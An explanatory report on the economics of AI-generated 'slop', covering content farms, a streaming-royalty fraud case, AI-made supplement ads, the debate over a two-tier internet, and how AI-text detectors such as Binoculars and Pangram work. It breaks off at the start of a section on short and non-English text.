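Suppose one video in 100 reaches a million views and the rest get almost none. A person who films ten videos a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one that reaches a million views. A maker who generates 300 has a 95% chance, and can expect three. If a video with a million views earns $500 and each video costs 50 cents to generate, the maker spends $150 and takes in about $1,500. Filming 300 videos at $50 each would cost $15,000.

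These numbers are invented, and in practice one video's chance of success can depend on the others. Viewers may tire of a format, or the platform may stop recommending near-copies. Makers can also improve their odds by copying what has already worked. Tang and Wikström, communication researchers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, found hundreds of TikTok videos in which AI-generated animals performed the same "motorbike dance", all made from one template. Some had tens of millions of views, and some accounts posted dozens of such videos a day. TikTok encourages frequent posting, advising creators to "continuously share fresh and diverse content" that doesn't need a large budget.

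### How fake streams take musicians' money

Music services commonly put part of their subscription income into a pool each month and divide it in proportion to streams. A song's income therefore depends on how often people play everything else.

Suppose a small service has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, of which $7 goes into the royalty pool. Each subscriber plays 1,000 songs a month, so the pool pays 0.7 cents per stream. A fraudster then uploads AI-generated songs and opens ten paid accounts, each of which plays those songs a total of 20,000 times a month.

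| | Before the bots | With ten bots |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the pool | $7,000 | $7,070 |
| Streams | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Payment per stream | 0.70 cents | 0.59 cents |
| Income of a band with 10,000 streams | $70.00 | $58.92 |
| Income of all the real musicians | $7,000 | $5,892 |
| Income of the fraudster | $0 | $1,178 |

Bots are 1% of the accounts but produce a sixth of the streams. The fraudster spends $100 on subscriptions and collects $1,178. The band loses 16% of its income, although its fans play its music as often as before.

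Michael Smith, a man from North Carolina, ran a scheme of this kind on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. According to AI Musicpreneur, a site about making music with AI, he used 1,040 bot accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, and made $1.2 million a year in royalties. That would be 661,000 streams a day at about half a cent each. Prosecutors said Smith used AI to create hundreds of thousands of tracks because so many plays of one song would have alerted the services (The Washington Times, 2026). Spread over 200,000 tracks, his daily streams would come to about three plays per track. Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit about $8.1 million. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026).

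AI songs can also take money from other musicians without any fraud. If the small service's real subscribers gave 100,000 of their million plays to generated songs, the makers of those songs would receive $700 of the $7,000. The songs would not increase the total unless they attracted new subscribers. Advertising revenue can grow without new users, because a song or video that keeps people listening or watching longer gives the platform more ad space to sell.

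YouTube stopped paying subscription royalties for fully AI-generated songs in December 2026, though these songs can still earn advertising money (Flynn, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*). Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's dealings with the recorded-music business, said low-effort tracks were "pulling market share and money away from human artists", but that the financial effect on artists had not been significant so far (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*). YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025. Smith's estimated yearly takings from four services combined equal about 0.015% of that.

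### Who the makers are and whom they aim at

Many of the makers Tang and Wikström observed were in countries such as India, Vietnam and China. One interviewee, Xiaonan, had lost his job at an internet company and now ran six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers. He said he had earned over US$5,500 from TikTok in one month. Many of the people who took his classes were housewives, students or unemployed. Another maker said some of them also drove for Uber or sold goods on the street. A stay-at-home mother preferred the work to driving passengers or delivering food because she could do it at any hour with just a phone.

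Their audiences are often far away. Abhishek's lesson covered a second Facebook page, "Dream Home", which showed AI-generated houses shaped like roosters and giraffes. He said its traffic was mainly American and therefore earned more per view. If American views pay $2 per thousand and Indian ones 20 cents, 100,000 American views earn $200, as much as a million Indian views. That money goes much further in rural India than in Chicago.

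Payment rules can have the same effect. TikTok's rewards programme covers only eight countries, including the United States, Germany and Brazil. Some creators elsewhere disguise their location to join, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *When Polarization Pays*, which draws on an investigation by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita. When X began to show where accounts were based, "Ivanka News" turned out to be in Nigeria and "MAGA Nadine" in Morocco. 404 Media's *America’s Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* blames such accounts almost entirely on platforms that pay for viral posts. Payment would explain why so many unconnected people run similar accounts, though an account's location doesn't reveal its owner's motive.

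High ad rates are only part of the reason Chinese video makers look abroad. A Chinese influencer told Tang and Wikström that makers had to do so because the domestic market for short videos was close to saturation. Some take popular videos from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, mute them and add AI narration in languages such as French, Swedish and Indonesian. They may run an "account matrix", their term for dozens of accounts for viewers in different countries. Indonesian viewers are unlikely to bring high ad rates, but translating a video into another language costs almost nothing.

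Some of the makers live in richer countries. A man in Mississippi said he made more than $10,000 a month from invented Facebook posts that he wrote with AI to provoke outrage (Michelle, 2026, *Content Creator's AI-Generated Facebook Posts Rake In $10K-Plus A Month*).

### Product videos on TikTok Shop

On TikTok Shop, the app's built-in store, video makers can earn a commission when viewers buy a product through their videos. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* follows Harry Chang, a New Zealander who promoted pills and powders from a company called Rosabella. For one video, Chang copied a script from another account and changed it to suggest that the supplement was a traditional remedy from Africa or Asia. He then generated two Black women, one to tell viewers to pay attention and a second to deliver the script from a stage, and gave the second a synthetic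 voice.

The video had 1.3 million views, and Chang said it made him $67,420. If that was his commission, he earned about $52 per thousand views, roughly ten times the $5 for a typical page in the website examples. A video that sells products can therefore be profitable with a much smaller audience than one that depends on ads. Chang favoured health products for older Americans and generated elderly presenters to promote them, because he thought viewers would trust people their own age more.

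Humann, a competing supplement company, sued Rosabella's owner, Ambrosia Brands, in February 2026. Humann alleges that Ambrosia coached video makers through a private chat channel and that they produced hundreds of videos, many with invented doctors making unfounded medical claims. Ambrosia replied that Humann had shown no facts establishing that Ambrosia induced or materially contributed to what others posted.

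A job advertisement linked to Rosabella asked for ten AI videos a day. Some brands now publish hundreds of posts a month without paying creators or sending out samples, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok Shop side hustlers are losing affiliate income to AI-generated influencer videos* (2026), a summary of reporting by Business Insider. As a result, people who film themselves with real products are losing sales. Makers of AI videos could eventually lose sales too, because TikTok gives sellers a tool that generates the clips.

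*TikTok Shop is filling with AI-generated product videos and avatars* (Shopifreaks, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that TikTok allows fully AI-made product videos if they carry a label and make no false claims. But according to Net Influencer, TikTok's US shop rules ban AI-generated voices in these videos, and creators who use such voices can lose commissions. The appliance maker SharkNinja bans AI content altogether and withholds commissions from those who post it.

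### Do the teachers earn more than the makers?

Xiaonan and two partners sell classes, and he charges for a chat group where he shares prompts, headlines and ways around platform rules. He told more than 1,000 viewers of a live tutorial that he had made $5,500 from TikTok in a month, so the figure also served as an advertisement. Tang and Wikström do not report how much he earned from teaching. If each student paid $50 (an assumed price), he would need 110 students a month to match his TikTok income, and more after paying his partners.

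Koebler told the Columbia meeting recorded by Weedon and colleagues that promoters actively recruit and train newcomers to earn money from American audiences. Promoters may teach their method because it has stopped working well and the fees now bring in more money. But a maker with six accounts reaches only a tiny part of TikTok's audience, so training 100 new competitors may also cost him very little.

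Some teachers also profit from what their students sell. Luca Washenko, Rosabella's founder, described himself as a lead coach in its chat channel. He said the company had paid creators more than $400,000 in a month and that individuals had made over $300,000. Rosabella gains from every sale a creator makes and pays no commission on videos that sell nothing.

Success stories are poor evidence of how the typical student does. In the earlier example, where one video in 100 succeeds, about 96 of 1,000 students who each posted ten videos would have at least one hit. A teacher could advertise those students' earnings even if the other 904 had made almost nothing. The best makers may well earn more than most teachers. But a teacher collects the fee whether or not the student succeeds, so the average teacher probably does better than the average student.

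## The case that people who do not pay are left with slop

Almost everything that content mills and AI video makers produce is free to the audience, because advertisers and platforms pay for it. In *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) argue that this is splitting internet users into "digital elites", who pay for good information, and "digital commoners", who get whatever advertising will support. Earlier digital divides were between people with internet access and people without it. Miklian and Hoelscher's essay for the Los Angeles Times, *The AI slop online is drowning democracy* (2025), calls the slop economy "a second-tier internet" for people who don't pay.

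### The argument step by step

1. Publishers put good reporting behind paywalls, because advertising no longer covers what it costs to produce.
2. The pages that stay free live on advertising, which pays for views whether or not the page is accurate.
3. Generative AI removes most of the cost of filling such pages, so cheap material multiplies around the free work that people still do.
4. Feeds and search engines reward engagement, so they carry the cheap material to people who never asked for it.
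5. People who cannot pay therefore get worse information than people who can, and democracy suffers.

As an American example, Miklian and Hoelscher contrast affluent, educated readers of *The New York Times* or *The Atlantic* with people who get free clickbait from Meta and TikTok. They expect worse in much of the developing world, where slop "can become the internet" when a population comes online quickly without much media literacy or strong institutions.

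They argue that voters who believe false stories decide badly, and that trivial and sensational material, even when it is true, takes up attention that people might have given to public affairs. They do not expect the market to correct itself, because an audience used to slop may reject a platform that offers something duller and more reliable. This gives companies a reason to keep supplying slop.

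The journalist Sara Morrison made the economic part of this case in December 2024 in *You'll get what you pay for*. Vox, she pointed out, had long treated free access as part of its mission but put up a partial paywall after its advertising slumped. The Verge followed a few months later, and CNN and Reuters announced plans of their own. Morrison expected paywalls to keep spreading, because more readers will pay as free alternatives get worse, which gives publishers more reason to charge. A paywall also blocks some of the software that collects articles for AI companies, so a publisher can sell those companies the articles instead. Brown Brothers Media's purchases fit the claim that free alternatives are getting worse, since *VegOut* and *Silicon Canals* stayed free but filled up with AI-generated articles.

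### What the developer survey can support

Much of Miklian and Hoelscher's article is about the people who build platforms. In mid-2024 they surveyed 421 software developers in Silicon Valley through the research firm RIWI. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Miklian and Hoelscher also asked what the developers would do if pressured to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens. About 74% said they would still build it, and 26% would refuse or raise it with someone senior.

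Developers at social media companies seemed the least likely to resist troubling requests. Over half would carry one out without significant objection, and nearly 90% had seen colleagues or managers build political or ideological bias into algorithms or content. Another 15% of the whole sample worked on products meant to help democracy, such as voting systems and fact-checking tools. Of these, 68% (only about 43 people) had seen their product unintentionally undermine democratic ideals.

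These answers are somewhat relevant to how platforms rank content, because if most developers build what their managers ask for, their private doubts are unlikely to stop a company from promoting slop. But the question was about surveillance, and the survey did not cover the people who use the products, so it cannot show that non-payers see more slop than payers. Miklian and Hoelscher call the results exploratory because the sample was not random, and they say their analysis cannot establish a causal link between developers' beliefs and the information divide.

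### Where the 40% figure comes from

Miklian and Hoelscher say AI-made material is 40% of the content people consume, citing a 2025 paper by Dirk Spennemann. Spennemann estimated from how often web pages used words that ChatGPT favours that at least 30% of the text on active pages, and probably closer to 40%, came from AI. His estimate doesn't measure consumption, because it doesn't account for how many people open each page.

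A later paper, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), also gave a lower figure for the stock, finding AI text on about one in four crawlable pages in August 2026. Such counts can miss much of the upper tier because many of the samples come from Common Crawl, which some paywalled sites block, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) noted.

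Even an accurate figure for the share of time the whole population spends on slop would not be enough to test the two-tier thesis, which is about the difference between people who pay for news and people who don't. Suppose 17% of people pay, everyone spends the same time online, and slop takes up 5% of payers' time and 6% of everyone else's. The overall share is about 5.8%. It would also be about 5.8% if payers saw no slop and everyone else spent 7% of their time on it.

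### Who pays for news

Publishers are trying to charge readers. *Subscriptions Are Rising at Big News Publishers* summarises a Reuters Institute survey in which 76% of respondents named subscriptions and membership as a main revenue focus, while 68% named display advertising. But many named both, and a publisher that sells advertising has a reason to keep some pages free to read.

Few people pay for online news. The share is about 17% globally and 10% in the UK, according to One Man and His Blog's (2026) coverage of the launch of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report. In Spain, 9.5% had paid in the past year and 88% had not, according to the University of Navarra's *Subscription, utility, and brand* (2026).

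These numbers make it hard to treat payment as the line between good and bad information. The abstract of Miklian and Hoelscher's article refers to billions of users "unable to pay", while their essay refers to people who "don't pay", a much larger group. Nine in ten people in Britain do not pay for online news. Many of them could afford to, so if all of them get only slop, poverty does not explain it.

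People who pay do not always get better information about public affairs, either. Among the Spanish payers, 29% paid for content they enjoyed as entertainment or a way to pass the time, and the same proportion paid for useful news they could not get free. Video platforms barely have a higher-quality paid tier. YouTube Premium subscribers pay to avoid advertisements, but YouTube still recommends videos to them from the same stock, including the AI-made ones.

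The worry about unequal access also predates ChatGPT. *Keeping out the Masses* (2019), a study of paywalls on widely used websites, warned that paywalls might create a "class system" on the web, with people who couldn't afford subscriptions turning to badly sourced or false news. AI can make that free material cheaper to produce and more plentiful. Whether this leaves non-payers worse informed depends on what else they can read for free.

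### What is still free

A great deal of good material is free. Wikipedia charges nothing, and British readers need no subscription for the BBC's news site, which the television licence fee pays for. That may be one reason so few people in Britain pay for other news. Smaller sites are mostly free too. In He and Govindan's comparison, more than nine in ten of the sites that were not machine-written had no subscription or donation links.

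By TAG's estimate, about 98% of automated ad spending on the open web still goes to pages that are not slop. Some of those pages are also poor, and ad spending does not measure what people read, but the free web still has a large income from pages other than slop.

These sources help only the people who use them, and on this point the evidence better supports Miklian and Hoelscher. More people now get online news from social media and video networks (54%) than from news organisations' own websites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Press Gazette reported from the same survey that the share who get news only from platforms has doubled from 6% to 12%. Traditional broadcasters are losing viewers, according to the Reuters Institute's *From broadcast news to streaming and platforms* (2026). Only 37% of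 people in the survey thought public service news was good for society.

A platform's ranking system decides how much slop reaches people who weren't looking for it. Jagjit Chawla, a vice president of product at Facebook, said in an interview that Facebook treats slop the same way as posts made by people. Li and Banks point out that this leaves users to do the sorting, because the system sends more of whatever they like or share. A rich user who likes AI kittens should therefore see more of them than a poor user who ignores them, which suggests a divide based on habit and interest as much as on money. The divide is also smaller than the thesis implies, since 88% of people still get some news outside platforms, and newspapers and broadcasters post on platforms too.

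The thesis is more plausible in poor countries. If a phone plan includes Facebook but charges for other data, even Wikipedia costs money to open. A reader's language may also have little on Wikipedia, and the state broadcaster may serve the government. The Philippine page "PH News Now", which invented a school grant, shows how widely a falsehood can spread on a free platform, but not that such pages make up much of what Filipinos see.

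Good free sources also need protection from AI text. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) cites research that found growing amounts of it on Wikipedia, and warns that such sites need more moderation. One of Wikipedia's volunteer editors may need an hour to check the references in a single generated article.

### Whether free AI assistants narrow the gap

A free chatbot could give a person without subscriptions a clear answer, in their own language, drawn from sources they would never have found. Local journalists interviewed for *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026) disagreed about whether AI systems can draw on the best reporting. Some said the systems get around paywalls and take away the media's livelihood. If so, chatbots for now narrow the gap between people who pay and people who don't, but weaken the publishers they depend on. Another said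 the systems only gather what is already public, which is often inaccurate, in which case chatbots pass on the faults of the free web.

Publishers' instructions to AI companies give some support to the second view. Many websites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors, called crawlers, should not visit. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared these files and found that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler completely, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites 0.77. An AI company that obeyed every file would have access to nearly all the misinformation sites and a smaller share of the reputable ones.

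But a robots.txt file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. A site may also block crawlers that collect training data but allow those that fetch pages to answer a user's question. AI companies can also pay for access. Nick Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, expects them to pay for current news even though they no longer need to buy training material. An assistant that can use such articles would give non-subscribers part of what subscribers pay for.

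Gorchinskaya, in *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”*, quotes Thompson but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Licensing deals tend to go to the largest publishers, while small ones lose visitors to AI summaries and get nothing in return. As small publishers close, more of the free content will come from people who want to sell something or manipulate readers, and AI assistants will turn it into answers that look factual. This forecast assumes that AI companies will not find it worth paying for a wider range of reporting.

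AI assistants could also create a divide between people who pay for news and people who don't. In *Generative AI and News Consumption* (2025), experts discussing imagined future news products worried that publishers would reserve their best AI features for subscribers and leave everyone else with poorer news and intrusive ads. For now, the people with the most to gain from assistants seldom use them for news. Only 10% of people get news from chatbots, and they are mostly younger people who already follow the news.

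### What would confirm or refute the thesis

| What to measure | Result that would support the thesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time that people with and without subscriptions spend on slop, at similar levels of education and interest in news | Non-subscribers spend a much larger share of their time on it, and the gap has grown since 2022 | The share is small in both groups, or the groups barely differ |
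| Where readers go when a free local newspaper starts to charge | Most who don't pay turn to slop | Most move to a public broadcaster or another sound free source |
| Accuracy of free and paid AI assistants on the same news questions | Free assistants are clearly less accurate | The two are about equally accurate |

The comparison in the first row has to control for interest in news. People who care about public affairs are more likely both to subscribe and to avoid junk, so a gap could appear even if paywalls had no effect. Researchers would also need to repeat the comparison in countries with and without strong public broadcasters. If non-payers saw a lot of slop only where good free sources were scarce, the thesis would hold for those countries but not for the internet as a whole.

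The claim that slop harms democracy needs different evidence, because a person can scroll past a hundred AI cartoons and still know who is standing for election. Researchers would have to show that people who see more slop come to know less about public affairs, or believe more falsehoods, than similar people who see less of it.

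## The cases that slop goes mostly unseen, or is old junk made faster

Miklian and Hoelscher's two-tier argument requires that people who don't pay encounter a lot of slop, and that it harms them in ways that earlier junk did not. Some sceptics dispute the first point and others the second, and a person can reject one while accepting the other. For example, someone might think AI junk would be a serious new danger if search engines didn't bury most of it, or accept that millions of people watch it every day but think it no worse than the tabloids.

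### Publishing is cheap but attention is scarce

About half of new English-language articles are mainly AI-generated, and that share has barely moved since early 2025, according to *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by the marketing agency Graphite. Graphite did not measure how many people read these articles but suspects they get less traffic than human-written ones. Its earlier study, *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, found that AI wrote only 14% of the articles in Google's results. Graphite thinks the growth stopped because publishers noticed that AI articles rank badly.

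Graphite has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It helps companies such as Adobe and Upwork attract visitors, so it benefits if they believe that generating articles isn't enough. Graphite also suggests that AI drafts may do better after heavy human editing, which is closer to what an agency can sell. This doesn't make its figures wrong, but its explanation for the plateau is a guess. If AI articles attracted nobody, mills should eventually publish fewer of them, but at one cent an article, a mill can afford to keep publishing for almost no readers.

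Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) had already made a similar argument about misinformation in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They reasoned that a larger supply of false stories increases consumption only if such stories were scarce or people wanted more than they could find, and they thought neither was true. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user read very few of them, and a small group of very active users read most. Generative AI makes false stories cheaper to produce, but it doesn't give people more time to read or make readers easier to reach.

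Reaching people can be very expensive. Online campaign ads on Google and Meta cost $1.35 billion during the 2024 US presidential election, according to *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 follow-up by Simon and Altay. It concludes that AI affected the 2024 elections around the world much less than many people had predicted. Even people who see a message often ignore it. In one experiment the paper cites, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

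The argument about attention can be written as a sum over all the sources that people use:

consumption share = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

Here a₁ is the share of all reading that goes to the first source, and s₁ is the share of that reading that is AI-made. The formula does not include the number of pages a source publishes. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that visitors to each kind of site open its AI-made and human-written pages equally often.

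| Kind of site | Share of new pages | Share of reading | AI-made part | Contribution to AI share of pages | Contribution to AI share of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known sites | 10% | 80% | 5% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Small ordinary sites | 50% | 18% | 20% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Content mills | 40% | 2% | 100% | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 50.5% | 9.6% |

AI writes half of the new pages but less than a tenth of what people read. If the mills doubled their output and gained no readers, AI's share of new pages would rise to about 65%, while its share of reading would stay at 9.6%.

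The well-known sites in this example supply twice as much AI-made reading as the mills do, because they have 40 times the audience. If they used AI for 10% of their pages instead of 5%, AI's share of reading would rise to 13.6%. A few popular sites are therefore a better guide to what people read than the number of mills. But editors may have checked much of the AI text on those sites, in which case it would not be slop by most definitions.

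### When filters fail

Search engines and feeds partly determine the audience shares in the formula and can change them quickly. If a feed raised the mills' share of reading from 2% to 20%, with the increase coming entirely from the well-known sites, AI's share of reading would be about 27%, even if nobody published any more pages.

Google Discover has helped content mills by showing millions of phone users invented stories that French banknotes would disappear and that a 25,000-year-old pyramid lay under a mountain, according to Weedon and colleagues. Search-ranking specialists run thousands of French-language AI news sites to exploit Discover for advertising money.

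Video feeds may be even less of a barrier, because they select for what keeps people watching. The argument about demand is also weaker for entertainment than for false news. Few people may be looking for false stories they can't find, but the unmet demand for very specific content that Kommers and colleagues describe could be vast. Suppose 200 people would watch a cartoon about one village's football club. At $5 per thousand views, it would earn $1. Nobody would spend $50 to make it, but a maker who could generate it for 50 cents would double their money. If there are millions of such small audiences, a larger supply will lead people to watch more AI-made material, though they will have to take the time from something else.

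The failure of OpenAI's Sora app, whose feed consisted entirely of AI-generated videos, suggests that this demand has limits. The app peaked at around a million users, fell to fewer than half that, and cost roughly $1 million a day to run. In March 2026, six months after releasing it, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Weedon and colleagues think synthetic videos do better when they are mixed with human posts. If so, many people may watch AI videos that appear in their feeds but have little interest in seeking them out.

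Small audiences can also add up. A million pages with 20 visits each a month would together get 20 million, and a study of the most popular pages would miss all of them. Pages on obscure subjects also face less competition, because a search engine can only rank pages that exist. The Tasmanian page about Weldborough's nonexistent hot springs had hardly any competition, and it needed only a few dozen readers to send 24 drivers on a detour.

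A page could influence people who never open it, because AI search tools use web pages to write their answers. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) describes a simulation in which Graphite asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic questions such as which San Francisco restaurant was best. Graphite first gave them real web pages as sources, then turned their answers into articles and used those as sources for later rounds. The models became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations. Real search tools draw on many other pages, and their makers keep adjusting them, so the simulation doesn't show that this is happening in those tools. Graphite also sells advice on appearing in AI answers, so it can profit both from this worry and from the claim that AI articles rank badly.

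### Cheap media before AI

Deni Ellis Béchard's *The Slop Cycle*, in Scientific American, traces complaints about cheap writing back to the Book of Ecclesiastes, which laments that there is no end to the making of books. After the printing press arrived, British printers sold ballads and small books for pennies, including to people who could not afford proper books. In the early 1700s, poor writers around Grub Street in London produced pamphlets, scandal and hack journalism for anyone who would pay. Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift wrote for the same market. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 used "grubstreet" for any "mean production", although Johnson had made his own early living in that world.

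According to Wright's *AI Slop Is Older Than You Think*, nineteenth-century newspapers filled their pages by copying each other's articles with slight changes. Falling production costs, loose copyright and a growing readership made copying profitable. Béchard expects AI to follow the same pattern. He thinks most AI slop is rubbish, but that people who dismiss everything made with AI will miss the few things worth keeping.

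These examples show that good work can come out of a cheap medium, but not how often it does. People still read Defoe, but nearly everything else from Grub Street is forgotten. The older media also gave people paid practice. Johnson earned a living on Grub Street while he learned his trade, and Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese trained with makers of cheap films in the 1960s and 1970s. But Brown Brothers Media dismissed many of its writers as it adopted AI, and people who run a mill that generates thousands of recipes get little practice in writing or cooking.

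AI video may be closer to the cheap films. In Digiday's *AI slop myths, debunked*, the filmmaker Omar Karim says some clips take days to get right. Someone who spends days on a clip is learning something, even if viewers call it slop.

### Whose taste decides?

Kommers and colleagues object to the word "slop" because it assumes that the material is inferior before anyone has asked what people do with it. They compare slop with kitsch, drawing on a 1939 essay by the American critic Clement Greenberg, who described kitsch as mechanical, formulaic entertainment that fed on real culture and was made for the "urban masses". They think this describes AI slop well. But Greenberg also counted the popular songs of Tin Pan Alley as kitsch, and Americans now call them the Great American Songbook.

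With that phrase, Greenberg was judging the audience as much as the songs. Kommers and colleagues cite the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people use taste to mark their social class. Calling a video slop can do the same by implying that only a foolish or uneducated person would enjoy it. Weedon and colleagues compare slop with fast food, which people may choose because they lack the money, time or energy for anything better. That comparison is kinder to the audience but still implies that the product is poor.

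The experts at the Columbia meeting disagreed about whether "slop" should be a term of criticism. Some preferred a neutral word, so that researchers wouldn't dismiss material that people value. But a negative word helps identify a problem that platforms and lawmakers might need to deal with.

The meeting's record includes the example of *Venezuela Retweets*, a news programme that began after Venezuela's disputed 2024 election. Human journalists produced the reports but used two AI-generated presenters so that they could stay out of sight and avoid the government's crackdown. The programme is a good reason not to suppress everything made with AI, but it isn't much of a defence of slop, because under most definitions a programme researched and written by journalists isn't slop.

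The argument about taste also fits some slop better than other slop. A person can enjoy Italian Brainrot without being mistaken about anything, but the drivers who went looking for a hot spring in Weldborough were wrong to think there was one. The copy-editors in Shaib and colleagues' study often marked the same passages as faulty, even though they could not agree on which texts were slop.

### When lower costs change the system

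Digiday describes AI slop as what people used to call spam, and many of the sites that publish it are ordinary content farms. The fraud-detection company Deepsee.io analysed about 20,000 sites in August 2025 and classed 70% of them as content farms. AI had generated 67% of the content on those farms, so about a third still came from people or from older methods such as copying. TAG found that 88% of slop also counted as made-for-advertising, which also suggests that much of it comes from ordinary content farms.

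But a Grub Street writer could fill only so many pages in a day, and some institutions still rely on that kind of limit. Faster production can overwhelm them. Suppose a magazine accepts stories from anyone and receives 100 a month. At ten minutes each, an editor can read them all in about 17 hours. If 2,000 AI-generated stories arrive as well, reading them all would take 350 hours. The editor may stop accepting work from strangers, and unknown writers would then lose a way to get published, even though no reader has seen any of the AI stories.

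In a contribution to the Columbia proceedings, Shane Culloty explains that music services used to catch junk uploads fairly easily because these were repetitive and rarely found listeners. Generated songs can all be different and can sound like human recordings, so the old spam rules work less well. Béchard also acknowledges that the gap between what slop costs its makers and what it costs everyone else "raises the stakes".

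### Are payments to blame?

A related argument is that slop is caused by the way platforms rank and pay for content, and that AI is only the latest tool for making it. Some of the discussion at the Columbia meeting treated slop as a product of systems that would create "slop-like outputs regardless of who generates them". Demand Media's history supports this, since the company chose its subjects based on ad prices long before ChatGPT existed.

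A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso shows how a maker responds to these rewards. Weedon and colleagues report that he tried motivational videos, then a man turning into a snake, whales raining from the sky and lions attacking pedestrians in Paris. He seemed to have little interest in French politics, but in December 2025 he posted a fake news report of a coup in France, which got more than 12 million views on Facebook and earned him €7. He then used his new fame to sell lessons in AI video at about €10 an hour.

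Facebook's feed gave the fake coup video an enormous audience, but cheap AI made the video possible. Its creator made his videos on a phone with OpenAI's Sora 2 model, and staging a convincing coup with actors would have cost far more than €7.

At $5 per thousand views, a page that gets 50 views earns 25 cents. Demand Media would have lost money paying a freelancer $15 to write it, but a mill that generates it for one cent makes a profit of 24 cents. Advertisers would have to cut the rate by more than 96%, to below 20 cents per thousand views, to make that page unprofitable for the mill. Publishers that employ reporters would go out of business long before the mills did. Payment rules can therefore reduce slop only if they distinguish it from better work, which is much harder than paying everyone less.

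Office workers send each other AI-written reports that look finished but have little substance, which researchers call "workslop". These reports earn nothing from views or ads, and no feed promotes them. Platform payments explain much of the slop on the open web and social media, but people also produce slop wherever it saves them effort and someone else has to read it.

### What the three views predict

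All three views are compatible with Graphite's finding that AI writes about half of new articles. They differ more on who reads or watches the material and on what would happen if platforms changed their rules.

| Disputed point | Slop is becoming the free tier | Slop goes mostly unseen | Slop is old junk made faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made share of what is published | High, especially on free pages | High, but a poor guide to what people see | High, partly because AI replaces junk that people used to write |
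| AI-made share of what people consume | High among people who don't pay, low among those who do | Far below the published share | May be high, but junk as a whole takes about as much time as before |
| Harm | People who don't pay become less well informed | Small, except where a search engine or feed promotes slop | Similar to that of earlier clickbait, and people come to value some of the material |
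| Containment | The market will not correct itself | Search engines and feeds already keep most of it out of sight | New ranking and payment rules work for a time, as they did against content farms |

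## How AI text is detected and how the errors are corrected

Testing these predictions on text requires knowing which pages a language model wrote, but few websites disclose this. Researchers therefore use detectors, programs that estimate from the text alone whether a model wrote it. A detector can flag human text as AI-made or miss text that a model wrote. Its false-positive rate is the share of human texts it flags, and its sensitivity is the share of AI-made texts it flags. An estimate of how much of the web is AI-made can be far off if researchers get either rate wrong.

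### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next token is (a token is a word or part of one) and choosing among the likely ones. Researchers can also run a model over a finished text and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. The average over all L tokens is the text's log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

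The average negative natural log of the token probabilities is 0.69 if every token had a probability of one in two, and 3.0 if every token had a probability of one in twenty. People tend to make less predictable word choices than models do, so a low average suggests that a machine wrote the text.

The perplexity test fails when the subject is odd. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector has only the answer, not the request, and "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely occur together. The answer's log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text.

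Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second, closely related model. It measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other on the same text, which is called cross-perplexity, and divides:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

An odd subject raises both numbers, so it has less effect on the ratio. Human writing averages about 1, and Binoculars classes anything below about 0.90 as machine-written. The capybara text scored 0.73. In the 2024 tests, Binoculars caught more than 90% of the AI text while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. It needed no training on examples of AI writing.

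However, human text that models have memorised is also predictable. The US Constitution scored 0.76, which classified it as machine-written. Two of the ten other famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested were also misclassified.

### Learning from examples

The other main approach is to train a classifier on texts whose origin is known. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how Pangram Labs, whose software NewsGuard uses, matched human texts with "mirrors" that language models wrote on the same subjects. Because the content was similar, the classifier had to learn differences in the writing. Most examples were easy for the classifier, so the company ran the first version over a large pool of human writing, collected the texts it wrongly flagged as AI, generated mirrors of those and retrained it.

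*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to text that a model has only edited, using a classifier that scores how heavily the text was edited. Researchers can download and run an open version. The company's commercial detector uses the same technology, according to *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026).

The commercial version does very well in small tests. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, and both detectors classified all 400 correctly. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of classifying all 200 human texts correctly.

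### Short, edited and non-English text

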